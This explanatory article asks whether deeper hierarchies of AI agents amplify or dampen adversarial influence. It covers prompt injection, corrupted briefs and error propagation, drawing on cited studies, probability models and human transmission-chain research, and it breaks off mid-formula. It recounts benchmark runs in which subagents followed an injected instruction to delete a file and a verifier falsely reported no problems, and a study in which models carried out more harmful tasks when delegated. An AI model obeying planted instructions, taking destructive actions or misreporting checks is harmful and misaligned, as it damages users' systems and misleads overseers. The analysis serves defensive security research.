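# Does delegation depth amplify or dampen adversarial influence in hierarchies of AI agents?

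## Delegation, depth and influence defined

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as a web search or a file edit, software carries it out, and the result is added to the text the model reads before its next step. Many agents now delegate parts of their work to other agents. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on the security of such delegation, describes the common arrangement, in which an orchestrator breaks a task into subtasks and assigns them to subagents, which may delegate further. The root agent, at the top of the resulting hierarchy, receives the user's task and gives the final answer. A subagent is any agent that another agent starts and instructs.

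A subagent near the bottom of a hierarchy may read a web page that contains a mistake, or an instruction that an attacker planted for it. The agents between that subagent and the user might weaken or strengthen the page's influence. Two people can disagree about which happened only because they are measuring different things.

### One task through two layers

Suppose a town council asks a root agent whether electric buses would cope with the local winters. The root agent starts two subagents, one to research costs and one to research cold-weather range. The range subagent finds its task too big and starts two more subagents, one to read bus operators' published test results and one to read the manufacturers' documentation. The range subagent merges their reports, and the root agent combines the result with the cost findings and answers the council.

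A brief is the instruction an agent writes for its subagent. A report is the result a subagent sends back, usually a summary. A hop is one transfer of content from one agent to the next. Delegation depth is the number of hops between the root agent and an agent that does the work. Here it is two for the agent that reads the test results and one for the subagent working on costs. Fan-out is the number of subagents that report to one agent, which here is two at both levels.

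Very little information passes between a main agent and its subagents. Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026) formally define this arrangement in *SearchSwarm* for a model they trained to delegate research. A subagent works from the brief alone, without the main agent's history, and the main agent receives the subagent's report but not the steps that led to it. Their system has only one level of delegation. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Create custom subagents*, subagents in Claude Code, a widely used coding tool, can start further subagents down to a fixed limit of five levels, and only the top-level subagent's summary returns to the main conversation.

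So the council's root agent sees only the range subagent's interpretation of the report on the test results, not the report or the results themselves. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, describe the same position for a chain in which agent A delegates to B and B to C. Under the scheme they consider practical, A monitors B's ability to monitor C instead of monitoring C itself.

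### Briefs go down, reports come up

The number of briefs grows with each layer of delegation. If every agent starts three subagents and there are two layers, three briefs from the root agent lead to nine more, and a wrong assumption in the root agent's plan can reach twelve agents. Lan and colleagues observe that subagents given only a bare instruction tend to search aimlessly or re-investigate facts that the main agent has already confirmed. They therefore require each brief to state why the subtask matters, what the main agent has established and what remains uncertain. This probably improves the research, but it also means that the root agent passes down its mistaken beliefs as established fact.

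Reports get shorter as they move up the hierarchy. In the same system, a subagent can work with a context of up to 64,000 tokens (word fragments), but a single turn of output, including the report, cannot exceed 8,000. A subagent that has filled its context can therefore report at most one eighth of that length, and a second layer compresses the material again. Wu and Gartner (2026) argue in *Context Cartography*, by analogy with map-making, that any such compression distorts, and that the choice is which distortions to accept. When one agent's summary leaves out a distinction that the next agent needs, the next agent receives text that reads well but means something else. For example, "180 kilometres at minus ten, with the cabin heating off" could become "180 kilometres at minus ten", and then "fine in winter". This argument is conceptual and does not rest on measurements.

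### What can travel between agents

An honest error is false or distorted content that nobody planted, such as the lost detail about the heating, a misread table or an invented source.

An injected goal is an aim that an outsider plants in material that an agent reads. This technique, called prompt injection, works because language models receive instructions and data as one stream of text. Developers try to mark which is which, but *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that the underlying technology "inherently does not distinguish between the two". The Record, a cyber security news site, gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV to approve it for interview, which the recruiting system follows instead of reading it as part of the document.

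Researchers call an injection indirect when it arrives in a web page, email or file rather than from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, most of them from 2025. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Participants could read the agent's conversation before writing their attack, which made their task easier than a real attacker's. But the success rate per attempt understates the chance that an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed.

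In a hierarchy, the outsider's text can also reach an agent through another agent's report. *Bounded Agents* lists messages from subagents, along with retrieved documents, among the untrusted data that an agent takes in. Claude Code scans every subagent's final report before the main agent reads it because, according to Anthropic, text from files and web pages can carry instructions aimed at the main conversation.

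A shift in values is a change in what an agent is willing to do, or in how it ranks competing aims, that no single planted sentence explains. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave models harmful tasks directly and then through another agent, the "principal", which could brief the model as its subordinate. GPT-5 fully carried out 22.5% of the tasks when it worked alone and 61.2% of the same tasks as the subordinate of a more permissive principal. Some of that gap may reflect ignorance of the harm more than willingness to do it, since the subordinate saw only the principal's brief, not the original request.

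### Four meanings of "amplify"

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark in which a root agent directs four subagents, one of which has a private instruction to pursue a risky goal. In one run, the user asked for Python best practices from a local page that contained an injected instruction to delete a file. A subagent fetched the page, deleted the file and returned the requested content. The root agent then had the work checked by a second subagent, which fetched the page itself, confirmed the title, headings and all nine topics, and carried out the same deletion. Nobody restored the file, and the final answer confidently summarized the page without mentioning that the file was missing. Only one of the four subagents had the private instruction, so at least one of the two that carried out the deletion was acting only on the instruction in the page.

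Whether the hierarchy amplified this attack depends on which of four quantities one has in mind:

- the chance that the influence reaches the root, meaning that it still shows in the root agent's answer or decisions;
- its strength on arrival, since a root agent may mention a false claim with heavy caveats or build its whole recommendation on it;
- the number of agents affected, anywhere in the hierarchy;
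- the harm done, whether or not the root agent ever learns of it.

None of the attack reached the final answer in this run, so there was no strength to measure there. But the attack spread from the worker to the checker, and the harm score was 100 out of 100. An evaluation based only on final answers would have counted this run in the hierarchy's favour.

A report can also be plainly false. In another run from the same benchmark, the user wanted one file made read-only, while a poisoned memory directed subagents to loosen the permissions on a different file. The first subagent did the user's task correctly. The second, which was supposed to verify the work, gave everyone write access to the other file and then reported that its check had found no problems.

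The measures can also disagree when averaged across runs. Mao and colleagues counted how often the root agent kept acting on the risky subagent's response after another subagent had contradicted it. This happened in every such run with Kimi-K2.6 at the root and in 48.6% of them with GPT-5.6-Sol. Yet the average harm score was lower for Kimi-K2.6 (13.6) than for GPT-5.6-Sol (20.5). Such a disagreement can arise because the harm score covers all runs, while the first measure covers only runs with a contradiction.

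Honest errors raise the same difficulty. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines a task-level amplification factor as the error rate of a multi-agent system divided by that of a single agent. If a single agent fails on 50% of tasks and the multi-agent system on 60%, the factor is 1.2. The paper also uses logs to estimate a trace-level factor, which measures the extra work caused by coordination failures. Across the paper's multi-agent designs, the task-level factor was about 1.1 to 1.3 and the trace-level factor about 4 to 17. The figure in "errors grow seventeenfold" is therefore the trace-level factor for the design with the least checking, not the increase in failed tasks.

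### What oversight means

Oversight of a hierarchy means that the root agent, or the person who reads its answer, can notice problems and correct them. Tomašev and colleagues' account of monitoring likewise includes both detecting failures and being able to intervene in real time.

Adversarial influence is hard to notice because people often read only the final answer. Most interfaces also offer a log of the agent's actions, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively, so an attack stays hidden in practice if the final response gives no clue. Whether the influence can be corrected depends on when the root agent changes course. Mao and colleagues examined this in runs where they had the root agent consult all four subagents and where evidence against one of the responses came back. The risk still spread in 13.4% of tasks when the root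 agent changed course before the first action, and in 56.5% when it did so afterwards. Completed dangerous actions left lasting harm in 96.1% of cases, so a root agent that learns of a deleted file an hour later can usually do little about it, even if the report is honest.

Dampening is therefore not always good. An injected goal that fades before it reaches the root cannot corrupt the final answer, but if it has already done damage lower in the hierarchy, the fading also removes the evidence of that damage.

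### Depth, position and rounds

Two other quantities resemble delegation depth. One is the position of a poisoned tool result within a single agent's run. In the competition above, the attacker's text was always in the last segment of one agent's transcript. Researchers also study whether such text works better early or late in the run, but moving it leaves delegation depth at zero because no other agent is involved. In the bus example, a poisoned test result is two hops from the root agent whether the subagent opens it first or fortieth.

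Depth can also mean the number of rounds of discussion. Kim and colleagues compare systems by "sequential depth", which counts the rounds of exchange between an orchestrator and its subagents, or the rounds of debate among equals. A root agent that goes back to the same three subagents five times has a sequential depth of five and a delegation depth of one. A finding about rounds does not carry over to layers, because more rounds give the root agent more chances to question what its subagents report, while more layers put it further from the evidence.

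### Filter or relay

A common intuition is that each layer of delegation filters out some adversarial influence, because each agent that handles a piece of content has its own training and may notice something odd or refuse to continue. Even if none does, summarising discards most of the text, including the attacker's.

The opposite intuition is that every layer trusts the one next to it. A subagent treats its brief as legitimate because its superior wrote it. The root agent treats a report as a finding because its own subagent wrote it, even when the report summarises a stranger's web page. Tomašev and colleagues borrow a term from organisation theory, the "zone of indifference", for the range of instructions that an agent carries out without scrutiny. They warn that if this zone is broad, each agent in a long chain acts as "an unthinking router rather than a responsible actor". Lan and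 colleagues have the same worry about reports passed upward, because errors accumulate if the main agent trusts them without scrutiny.

The experiment by Ying and colleagues supports both intuitions, at least for briefs. They gave 49 harmful tasks to single agents and then to pairs, with the same model as principal and subordinate. DeepSeek-V3.2 fully carried out 15 of the tasks alone and 38 as a pair. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 10 to 2, mostly because the principal refused outright. GPT-5 doesn't clearly support either intuition. Its principal passed on a brief with the harmful intent intact in just one task, but its subordinate still fully carried out 18, so briefs rewritten to look harmless still led to harmful work.

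The comparison is flawed because the principals also worked under a system prompt that pressed them to complete the task. Some of DeepSeek's rise may come from that pressure rather than from delegation. Claude's fall is more striking because the pressure should have pushed the other way. Every pair had a delegation depth of one, so the comparison doesn't show whether a second layer would repeat the effect of the first.

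## The arithmetic of survival, branching and correction

Crude models can show what further layers of delegation would do if each had the same effect as the first. All of these models assume some form of independence that real agents often violate, but they explain why the same agents can seem to dampen adversarial influence in one comparison and amplify it in another.

### Survival along one path

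The survival rate, s, is the probability that a piece of content is still present or effective after one hop. Suppose an attacker has planted a false range figure in a document that one of the council's subagents reads, and each agent on the way up keeps the figure with probability s. The figure gets through only if every agent keeps it, so the chance at depth d is s^d. With s = 0.3, that is 30% after one hop, 9% after two and 2.7% after three. With s = 0.9, it is still 73% after three hops. For any s below 1, adding a layer lowers the chance that a false figure read by any one leaf (an agent that starts no subagents) reaches the top.

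This formula treats the hops as independent and s as the same for every text. When either assumption fails, the attacker usually benefits. Suppose a third of planted texts read like important findings and survive each hop with probability 0.9, while the rest always vanish at the first hop. The average survival rate over the first hop is still 0.3, but after three hops 24% of the texts remain, nine times as many as the formula predicts. Any variation in s between texts makes the one-hop average understate survival over several hops. Layers that run the same model also tend to pass or drop the same texts. If they always did, three layers would filter no better than one.

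### More layers or more leaves

A deeper hierarchy usually also has more leaves. If every agent above the bottom has fan-out b, a hierarchy of depth d has b^d leaves. If a share q of the leaves have read something poisoned, the expected number of poisoned items that reach the root is q(bs)^d. The table shows this number for q = 0.01.

| Hierarchy | Leaves | s = 0.2 | s = 0.3 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
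| Depth 1, fan-out 4 | 4 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.036 |
| Depth 2, fan-out 4 | 16 | 0.006 | 0.014 | 0.13 |
| Depth 3, fan-out 4 | 64 | 0.005 | 0.017 | 0.47 |
| Depth 1, fan-out 64 | 64 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.58 |

Each added layer multiplies the expected number of arrivals by bs. With s = 0.3 and a fan-out of b = 4, bs is 1.2, so expected arrivals rise from 0.012 to 0.017 as the hierarchy grows from one layer to three. But if the same 64 leaves report directly to the root, the expected number is 0.19, eleven times as high. Comparing a small flat team with a large deep one therefore suggests that depth amplifies adversarial influence, while comparing hierarchies that each have 64 leaves suggests that depth dampens it.

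The last row is probably too high, because an agent that reads 64 reports at once is likely to keep less of each than an agent that reads four. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) lets the survival rate depend on fan-out. If an agent that receives b items keeps each with probability 1/b, every tree delivers the same expected number of items to the root, whatever its shape. In the example, that number would be 0.01 for both hierarchies with 64 leaves, so depth would make no difference.

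A less extreme version sets the survival rate at C·b^(−x), where C is the chance that an item survives with no competition and x describes how strongly crowding reduces survival. If each leaf supplies one item, a tree with N leaves and depth d delivers C^d·N^(1−x) items. The factor N^(1−x) doesn't depend on depth, so the three-layer tree delivers C² times as many items as the flat one. He estimated C at 0.57 for honest search results. At that value, three layers would reduce the number delivered by a factor of three instead of eleven. Crowding may have less effect on text that an attacker wrote to stand out.

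He also argues that depth protects the root agent's context, which is the only one that lasts for the whole task. A flat root reads all 64 items, while a root above three layers reads four summaries. If every item has a 1% chance of being wrong, the flat root's context stays clean in 53% of tasks and the deep root's in 96%. The 96% figure assumes that a summary of sixteen leaves is wrong as often as a single leaf, which is roughly right in the branching model only when bs is close to 1. With s = 0.9, each of the four summaries has a 12% chance of containing poisoned content, so the deep root's context stays clean in only 59% of tasks and loses most of its advantage over the flat root's.

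The expected number of poisoned items also doesn't show whether they arrive together. If each leaf has an independent 1% risk, at least one poisoned item reaches the flat root in about 17% of tasks (at s = 0.3). If instead all 64 leaves read the same poisoned page in 1% of tasks, the expected number is still 0.19, but about nineteen items reach the root together in each of those tasks. The root agent may well mistake them for independent confirmation.

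### Corrupted briefs

A poisoned leaf has only one path to the root, but a corrupted brief at the root has b^d paths to the agents d layers down, where b is the number of subagents per agent. This is because each agent that adopts the corrupted brief writes it into the briefs of all its own subagents. If each subagent that receives it adopts it with probability s, the expected number of affected agents d layers down is (bs)^d. With b = 4 and s = 0.3, this number rises from 1.2 in the first layer to 1.4 in the second and 1.7 in the third, while the expected share of agents affected falls from 30% to 9% to 2.7%. The corruption is therefore spreading if measured by the number of affected agents in each layer, and fading if measured by their share of the layer.

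The number of affected agents grows when s exceeds 1/b, which probability theorists call the percolation threshold. *Broadcasting on Trees and the Ising Model* (Evans, Kenyon and colleagues, 2000) recounts that keeping each link of an infinite regular tree with a probability below 1/b leaves only finite clusters, while a probability above 1/b leaves some infinite ones. Even above the threshold, a particular corruption can die out. In 42% of runs of the example, no agent in the third layer adopts the brief, and in an endlessly deep hierarchy the corruption would eventually disappear in about 60% of runs.

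These percentages hold only if subagents decide independently. Four copies of one model that read nearly the same brief are more likely to comply together or refuse together. In the extreme case where all agents in a layer make the same decision, the expected number of third-layer agents that adopt the brief is still 1.7, but that average reflects a 2.7% chance that all 64 adopt it. A test with a few dozen runs could easily miss that outcome.

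### Influence that fades by degrees

Survival is all or nothing, but a planted claim often shifts one agent's output a little and the next agent's by less. An agent's gain, g, is the size of the shift in its output divided by the size of the shift in its input. If a false figure raises one subagent's estimate of the buses' winter range by 50 kilometres and each later agent has a gain of 0.6, the next three agents raise their estimates by 30, 18 and about 11 kilometres.

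After d hops at gain g, a fraction g^d of the original shift remains. Gains of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 leave 0.73, 0.22 and 0.03 of it after three hops. Survival rates compound in the same way, but a survival rate of 0.3 leaves the full false claim in 2.7% of runs after three hops, while a gain of 0.3 leaves 2.7% of the shift in every run. If a claim can both vanish and weaken, with survival rate s, the expected shift after d hops is (sg)^d of the original. The gain can also exceed 1, for example when each agent drops one of the hedges it received. At a gain of 1.2, the 50-kilometre shift grows to 86 kilometres after three hops.

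Fan-out can lower the gain. If an agent averages four estimates and only one is false, it passes on a quarter of the shift in that estimate, and after three such layers less than 2% remains. This dilution disappears if all four estimates draw on the same poisoned page, because the average then shifts as much as each estimate does.

The gain model also assumes that outputs change in proportion to inputs, but decisions don't. If the council's routes need 200 kilometres and the honest estimate is 195, adding 11 kilometres changes the decision from no to yes. If the honest estimate is 150, the same shift leaves the decision at no. So even a small average gain can change the decision when the honest estimate is close to the threshold.

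### Loops and the threshold for spread

In the models so far, content moves in one direction and crosses each link once. Agents that keep exchanging messages can pass a claim back and forth and get repeated chances to correct it. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts a model from epidemiology to this case.

Let A be the connection matrix, a table with one row and one column for each agent. An entry is 1 if the row's agent reads the column's agent and 0 otherwise. Let p(t) be the list of probabilities that each agent holds a certain false claim in round t. During a round, an agent that holds the claim drops it with probability δ, the correction rate. An agent that doesn't hold it picks it up with probability β, the adoption rate, from each agent it reads that does. While the claim is rare, almost every agent is still free to adopt it and hardly any agent hears it twice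 in one round, so approximately

p(t+1) = (1 − δ)p(t) + βA p(t).

In the long run, multiplying by A enlarges such a list by a factor of ρ per round, where ρ is the spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. An early false claim therefore grows by a factor of 1 − δ + βρ per round. It spreads exactly when βρ, the adoption rate times the spectral radius, exceeds the correction rate δ. *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) shows that for a wide range of disease models on two-way networks, the network's shape affects the threshold only through ρ.

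The spectral radius, ρ, measures how quickly the number of routes through a network grows with their length. If a root agent exchanges messages with four subagents, there are four routes of two steps that start and end at the root, and sixteen of four steps. The number quadruples with every two added steps, which is equivalent to doubling with each step, so ρ = 2. If all five agents read one another, ρ = 4. With an adoption rate of 0.2, the correction rate must be above 0.4 to contain a claim in the first arrangement and above 0.8 in the second.

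If reports only travel up a tree, the spectral radius of A is zero, because no route is longer than the tree's depth and high enough powers of A are therefore zero. *Functional Integration of Ecological Networks through Pathway Proliferation* gives the general rule that the largest eigenvalue is zero when a network has no cycles and at least 1 when it has a cycle. Sustained growth therefore needs a loop. A root agent that rewrites its briefs after reading the reports would create one, as would a memory file that later agents consult or a conversation that all agents share. In a system that mixes loops with one-way links, only the agents in the loops can keep a claim circulating. *Estimates of the reproduction ratio from epidemic surveillance may be biased* (2023) similarly restricts its analysis of epidemics to communities that can all infect one another, directly or indirectly.

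Depth matters again if every agent keeps exchanging messages with its superior and its subagents. The spectral radius is then 2√b·cos(π/(d+2)), where b is the fan-out and d is the depth. For a fan-out of four, it is 2 at depth one, 2.8 at depth two and 3.2 at depth three, and it never reaches 4. A flat hierarchy with the same 64 leaves as the depth-three one, all directly under the root, has a spectral radius of 8. With an adoption rate of 0.2, the depth-three hierarchy needs a correction rate above 0.65 to stop the spread, while the flat one would need 1.6, which is impossible for a probability. Here too, depth makes spread easier when the hierarchy grows with it and harder when the number of leaves stays fixed.

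A corrupted brief can spread widely through a hierarchy whose spectral radius is zero, because the radius describes long-run behaviour and a one-way hierarchy runs out of layers before then. With a fan-out of four and an adoption rate of 0.9, the brief reaches about 4, 13 and 47 agents in successive layers, and stops only because there are no more layers. *Structure and dynamical behaviour of non-normal networks* (2018) studies such temporary growth in networks that are stable in the long run, and *Broken detailed balance and entropy production in directed networks* (2024) identifies one-way networks without cycles as the extreme case of the asymmetry that produces it. In one of the tests by Xie and colleagues, 92% of the agents in a one-way chain of five, which also has a radius of zero, ended up repeating a planted codeword. According to the 2018 paper, an early surge can also tip a system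 into a different stable state. Among agents, this might happen if the surge leads them to store the claim in lasting memory.

The threshold model assumes that each message is an independent attempt to persuade and that agents' states are independent of one another. Both assumptions fail when three subagents copy the same page. Their repetition may add almost nothing if the agent reading their reports has already rejected the claim, or a great deal if it treats the reports as three independent sources.

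### Relays cannot add evidence

Repeating a claim can spread it without adding evidence for it. The data processing inequality makes this exact. Mutual information, written I(X;Y), measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. If X affects Z only through Y, then I(X;Z) can't be larger than I(X;Y). Let X be the bus operators' test results, Y the report of the subagent that read them, and Z the range subagent's merged report. If Y leaves out whether the cabin heating was on, the range subagent can't recover that fact by studying Y more carefully.

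The inequality also applies to an attacker's text, so each relay can lose information about what the attacker wrote but cannot add any. It does not limit the damage, which can grow on the way up even as evidence about where the influence came from shrinks. "The check found no problems" is a single bit, yet it can be enough for a root agent to approve an irreversible action. The inequality also allows a gain above 1. An agent that doubles every deviation it receives doubles the planted shift, but it doubles the honest noise as well, so the next reader learns nothing more about the source.

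The inequality no longer applies when Z has another route to X, and designers often want one. A range subagent could open the test results itself, or know from its training that batteries lose range in the cold. But another route to the source also gives anything an attacker planted there another way to reach Z. The checker in the benchmark by Mao and colleagues came to repeat the deletion this way.

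### Many noisy copies of one message

Evans and colleagues work out when sending copies down many branches can make up for some of the loss along each path. In their model, the root of a tree holds a random bit and passes it to b children. Each child receives the wrong value with probability e, independently of the others, and passes on what it received. They ask whether someone who sees only the bottom layer can guess the root's bit better than by tossing a coin, however deep the tree is.

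If each hop flips the bit with probability e, a single path delivers the root's bit correctly after d hops with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2e)^d. For e = 0.2, that is 80% after one hop, 61% after three and barely over 50% after ten, so one path isn't enough to recover the bit in a deep tree. The whole bottom layer is enough if b(1 − 2e)² is above 1, where b is the fan-out. With a fan-out of four and e = 0.2, the value is 1.44, and a guess based on the bottom layer stays better than chance at any depth. With e = 0.3, the value is 0.64, and the bottom layer of a deep tree holds almost no information about the root.

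The square comes from comparing signal with noise. *Survey*, Mossel's review of information flow on trees, counts each bit as +1 or −1 and adds up the bottom layer. The root's bit moves this sum by (b(1 − 2e))^d, while random variation spreads it by about the square root of the number of agents in that layer, b^(d/2). The signal outgrows the noise if b(1 − 2e) is greater than √b, which is the same condition.

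For agents, the bit could be whether the root's original brief was honest or corrupted, and the guesser could be an auditor who inspects only the work at the bottom. A link with error rate e is equivalent to one that copies faithfully with probability 1 − 2e and otherwise passes on a coin toss. With a fan-out of four and e = 0.3, each link copies faithfully with probability 0.4. Since 4 × 0.4 is above 1, unbroken chains of the corrupted instruction can run to any depth. But these values are below the broadcasting model's threshold, so the auditor can't distinguish those chains from chance. Influence can therefore persist after the auditor can no longer infer its origin from the results.

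Recovering the root's bit also depends on what the intermediate agents pass on. Evans and colleagues note that if each agent reports upwards just the majority verdict of its three subagents, recovery works only for error rates below 1/6 (about 17%), whereas counting the entire bottom layer works up to 21%. Agents can close this gap by passing on the tally ("seven of nine sources say yes") instead of the verdict, and the number of bits needed grows only in proportion to the depth.

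All this assumes that errors are independent. If sibling agents always err together, b copies give no more information than one. The exact threshold also holds only for two values with equal error rates in both directions, and Mossel lists several richer cases as unsolved. A more basic problem, which He raises, is that subagents in ordinary hierarchies usually work on different subtasks, so their reports aren't copies of the same message. For example, the council's cost subagent can't correct a mistake about range.

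### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

A designer can create the missing redundancy by giving several agents the same question. The classic analysis is by von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures that appeared in print in 1956. Three copies of a machine compute the same result, and a voter outputs the majority. The voter itself fails with probability e. If each copy is wrong with probability x, independently of the others, at least two are wrong with probability 3x² − 2x³, and the output is wrong with probability

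e + (1 − 2e)(3x² − 2x³).

If voters fail 8% of the time and 20% of the inputs are wrong, successive layers of voting reduce the error to 16.7%, 14.3% and 12.6%, and it settles just under 11%. If voters fail 20% of the time, the error from the same inputs rises at every layer towards 50%, where the output is worthless. The threshold is a failure rate of 1/6, as for the majority verdicts above, because the two calculations are identical.

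So depth can reduce error when each layer corrects errors made by the layer below. But a single output can't be more reliable than the last component that handles it, which in a hierarchy of agents is the root.

The method also needs a very large number of components. Von Neumann's strict proof requires components that fail less than 0.73% of the time, and it roughly triples their number for each step of the computation. He estimated that 160 steps would take more components than there are electrons in the universe. He then found a scheme that needs fewer components, which carries each message on a bundle of parallel lines and repeatedly restores the majority within the bundle. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would still have needed bundles of about 14,000 lines to run for eight hours between errors, assuming components that fail 0.5% of the time.

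The improvement depends on the copies failing independently. Without that assumption, the only general guarantee is that the error after a vote is at most e + 3x, and this bound grows at every step. Von Neumann therefore shuffled the lines between votes. He also warned that a machine with feedback may store its errors and keep repeating them.

Agents lose this independence when they share a source. If three subagents are each independently wrong 10% of the time and the voter never fails, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If all three believe the same poisoned page in 5% of tasks, the majority is wrong at least 5% of the time, and adding more subagents that read the same page doesn't lower that minimum. An attacker therefore has a strong reason to choose a page that all the subagents will read.

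## What people do to messages passed along a chain

A survival rate measures how much of a message gets through a hop, but not how the surviving part changes. People who pass on a story from memory shorten it and tend to change it in a particular direction. Psychologists have studied both effects since the 1930s with transmission chains, experiments in which each participant passes on what they received from the one before.

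### Serial reproduction

In serial reproduction, a method the psychologist Frederic Bartlett described in *Remembering* (1932), one participant reads a text or looks at a picture and later reproduces it from memory. The next participant sees only that reproduction, and so on down the chain. *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) reviews Bartlett's findings. Texts became much shorter, until only the gist remained. They also became more coherent and closer to what the participants already knew. English participants who read Native American folk tales dropped supernatural elements that made no sense to them, or replaced them with familiar events. Bartlett concluded that people seldom replicate what they remember, but keep an overall impression and rebuild the rest from existing knowledge.

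His evidence was fairly informal. He used complicated stories and pictures and did not establish his participants' biases beforehand. Later researchers tried to replicate a well-known series in which copies of a drawing came to look more and more like a face, but found no consistent tendency of that kind.

Bartlett also did not think that memory always distorts, although Ost and Costall find in *Misremembering Bartlett* that psychologists often attribute this view to him. His theory implies that people should recall familiar kinds of material fairly well. In one test, an urban legend about a vanishing hitchhiker survived five reproductions better than "The War of the Ghosts", a tale from Bartlett's experiments. Participants also recalled more for a strict audience than for a lenient one, so the loss at each hop depends partly on what the next person demands.

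Researchers now usually start several parallel chains with the same material. If all of them change it in the same way, the cause is probably something the participants share rather than one person's quirk. *Bartlett revisited* also compares chains with people who recall the same list of words several times on their own. These people's recall of the original words held steady, while chains lost more of the words at every link. Related words that had never been on the list stayed about equally common in both conditions. Errors therefore made up a growing share of the words recalled in the chains, even though the number of errors did not grow.

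### Which content survives

Mesoudi, Whiten and Dunbar (2006), in *A bias for social information in human cultural transmission*, tested whether people pass on social information better than other information by sending texts along ten chains of four people. People passed on more of the gossip about intense relationships between other people, and did so more accurately, than equivalent information about one person's behaviour or the physical environment. A second experiment, which controlled for how coherent the texts were as stories, gave the same result. People passed on information about ordinary social interactions about as well as gossip, so the advantage probably doesn't depend on scandal.

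Surprising content can have an advantage too. Mesoudi and Whiten describe an experiment in which items that broke a few common intuitions survived better than items that broke none or were merely bizarre. A ghost that has human intentions but passes through walls breaks a few intuitions in this way. Breaking too many makes a story harder to remember. Chains may therefore preserve some content that receivers find odd.

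The length of the chain also matters. *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* describes an experiment with a story in which some details fit gender stereotypes and others contradicted them. The first and second participants still reproduced the contradicting details, but according to Mesoudi and Whiten, such chains gradually converge on the stereotypes. A test of one or two hops could easily miss this drift.

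### Less detail, more alarm

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, measured separately how much detail messages lost and how their direction changed. They ran 15 chains of about ten people each, who discussed triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles with different views of its safety, then discussed it freely with the second person, who then talked to the third, and so on.

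The researchers identified 61 pieces of information in these conversations. In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 of them. Thirteen reached the second position and three reached the end, all distorted. Participants also introduced seven new pieces, two of which were among the five in the final conversation. Across all chains, losses were heaviest in the first two conversations. After that, each piece had about an 80% chance of surviving each hop.

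The researchers also had each sentence classed as alarming, reassuring or neutral. Reassuring sentences disappeared faster than alarming ones. By the tenth position, about 24% of the alarming sentences and 11% of the reassuring ones remained, according to the fitted curves. The chains amplified alarm only as a share of what was left. The ratio of alarming to reassuring sentences roughly doubled, but the number of alarming sentences fell by about three quarters.

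Participants who considered triclosan more dangerous tended to pass on a more alarming version, though the correlation was weak (0.25). How much participants changed their minds correlated more strongly (0.55) with the gap between their earlier view and the message they heard. Part of this second correlation is an artefact, because both quantities are calculated using the first score. Someone who happens to give a low first score will tend to show both a larger gap and a larger rise, even if the message has no effect. The first score was also only a rough guide to participants' views on triclosan, since they didn't know the chemical and the questionnaire asked about chemicals in food and cosmetics generally.

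Moussaïd and colleagues then simulated chains in which each person's view moves part of the way towards the message they receive, and they pass on a version shifted towards their new view. A neutral message passed along a chain of worried people became more alarming until it matched their initial opinion, and the original had no lasting effect. Even among neutral people, a neutral message could drift to either extreme as small random changes built up. The simulations use a deliberately simple rule for how messages change, so the experiment supports the drift better than the extremes.

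### Copying or rebuilding

An attractor is a form towards which messages drift when people pass them on repeatedly. The anthropologist Dan Sperber uses this idea to explain how a story can stay recognisable for centuries although nobody repeats it word for word. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?* (Acerbi and Mesoudi, 2015) gives the example of Cinderella. The wording changes with every narrator, but the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother remain, perhaps because they are especially memorable.

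Sperber, Claidière and others argue that people reconstruct most cultural content each time they pass it on. Boyd and Richerson developed the standard view in cultural evolution research, which gives more weight to faithful copying and to selection between versions. Parents, for instance, usually choose a baby's name from those already in use and don't alter it.

Selection needs competing versions of a message to choose from, and it can only keep or drop what they already contain. Reconstruction works even if everyone receives the same version, and it can restore what an earlier narrator left out. If one narrator forgets the stepmother, a listener who knows similar stories may put her back. A planted detail that fits a familiar pattern could likewise reappear after someone has removed it.

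Claidière and Sperber later widened "attraction" to include every directional change in culture, with selection between faithful copies as a special case. Acerbi and Mesoudi consider this confusing and prefer to reserve the term for changes that people make during transmission. They see copying and reconstruction as two ends of a continuum, and think the balance between them varies with the subject and the level of detail examined.

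A single performance can involve both copying and reconstruction. In *Evaluating the relative contributions of copying and reconstruction processes in cultural transmission*, participants learned a sequence of notes and had to play it correctly ten times in a row. This requirement preserved the order of the notes but did not cover their timing, which was free to change from one participant to the next. A check at each step of a chain may therefore protect only the property it tests.

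### A chain of Bayesian learners

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved where a chain ends up if everyone in it follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. Each person starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every hypothesis before any message arrives. In a process called iterated learning, each person receives a message from the previous person, updates their beliefs, adopts one hypothesis and produces a new message from it. The hypotheses are languages and the messages are sets of utterances, but the mathematics also applies to other claims. The prior reflects how much evidence a person would need before adopting a hypothesis, and it need not be innate.

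Let p(h) be the prior probability of hypothesis h, and p(d|h) the probability that someone who holds h sends message d. After receiving d, a person gives h the posterior probability

p(h|d) = p(d|h)p(h) / p(d),

where p(d) is the probability of the message averaged over all hypotheses, weighted by the prior. Assume that people sample from their posterior, which means that they adopt a hypothesis 30% of the time if they give it a probability of 30%.

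Now suppose that one person's hypothesis already follows the prior, so that their messages occur with probability p(d). The next person adopts h with probability

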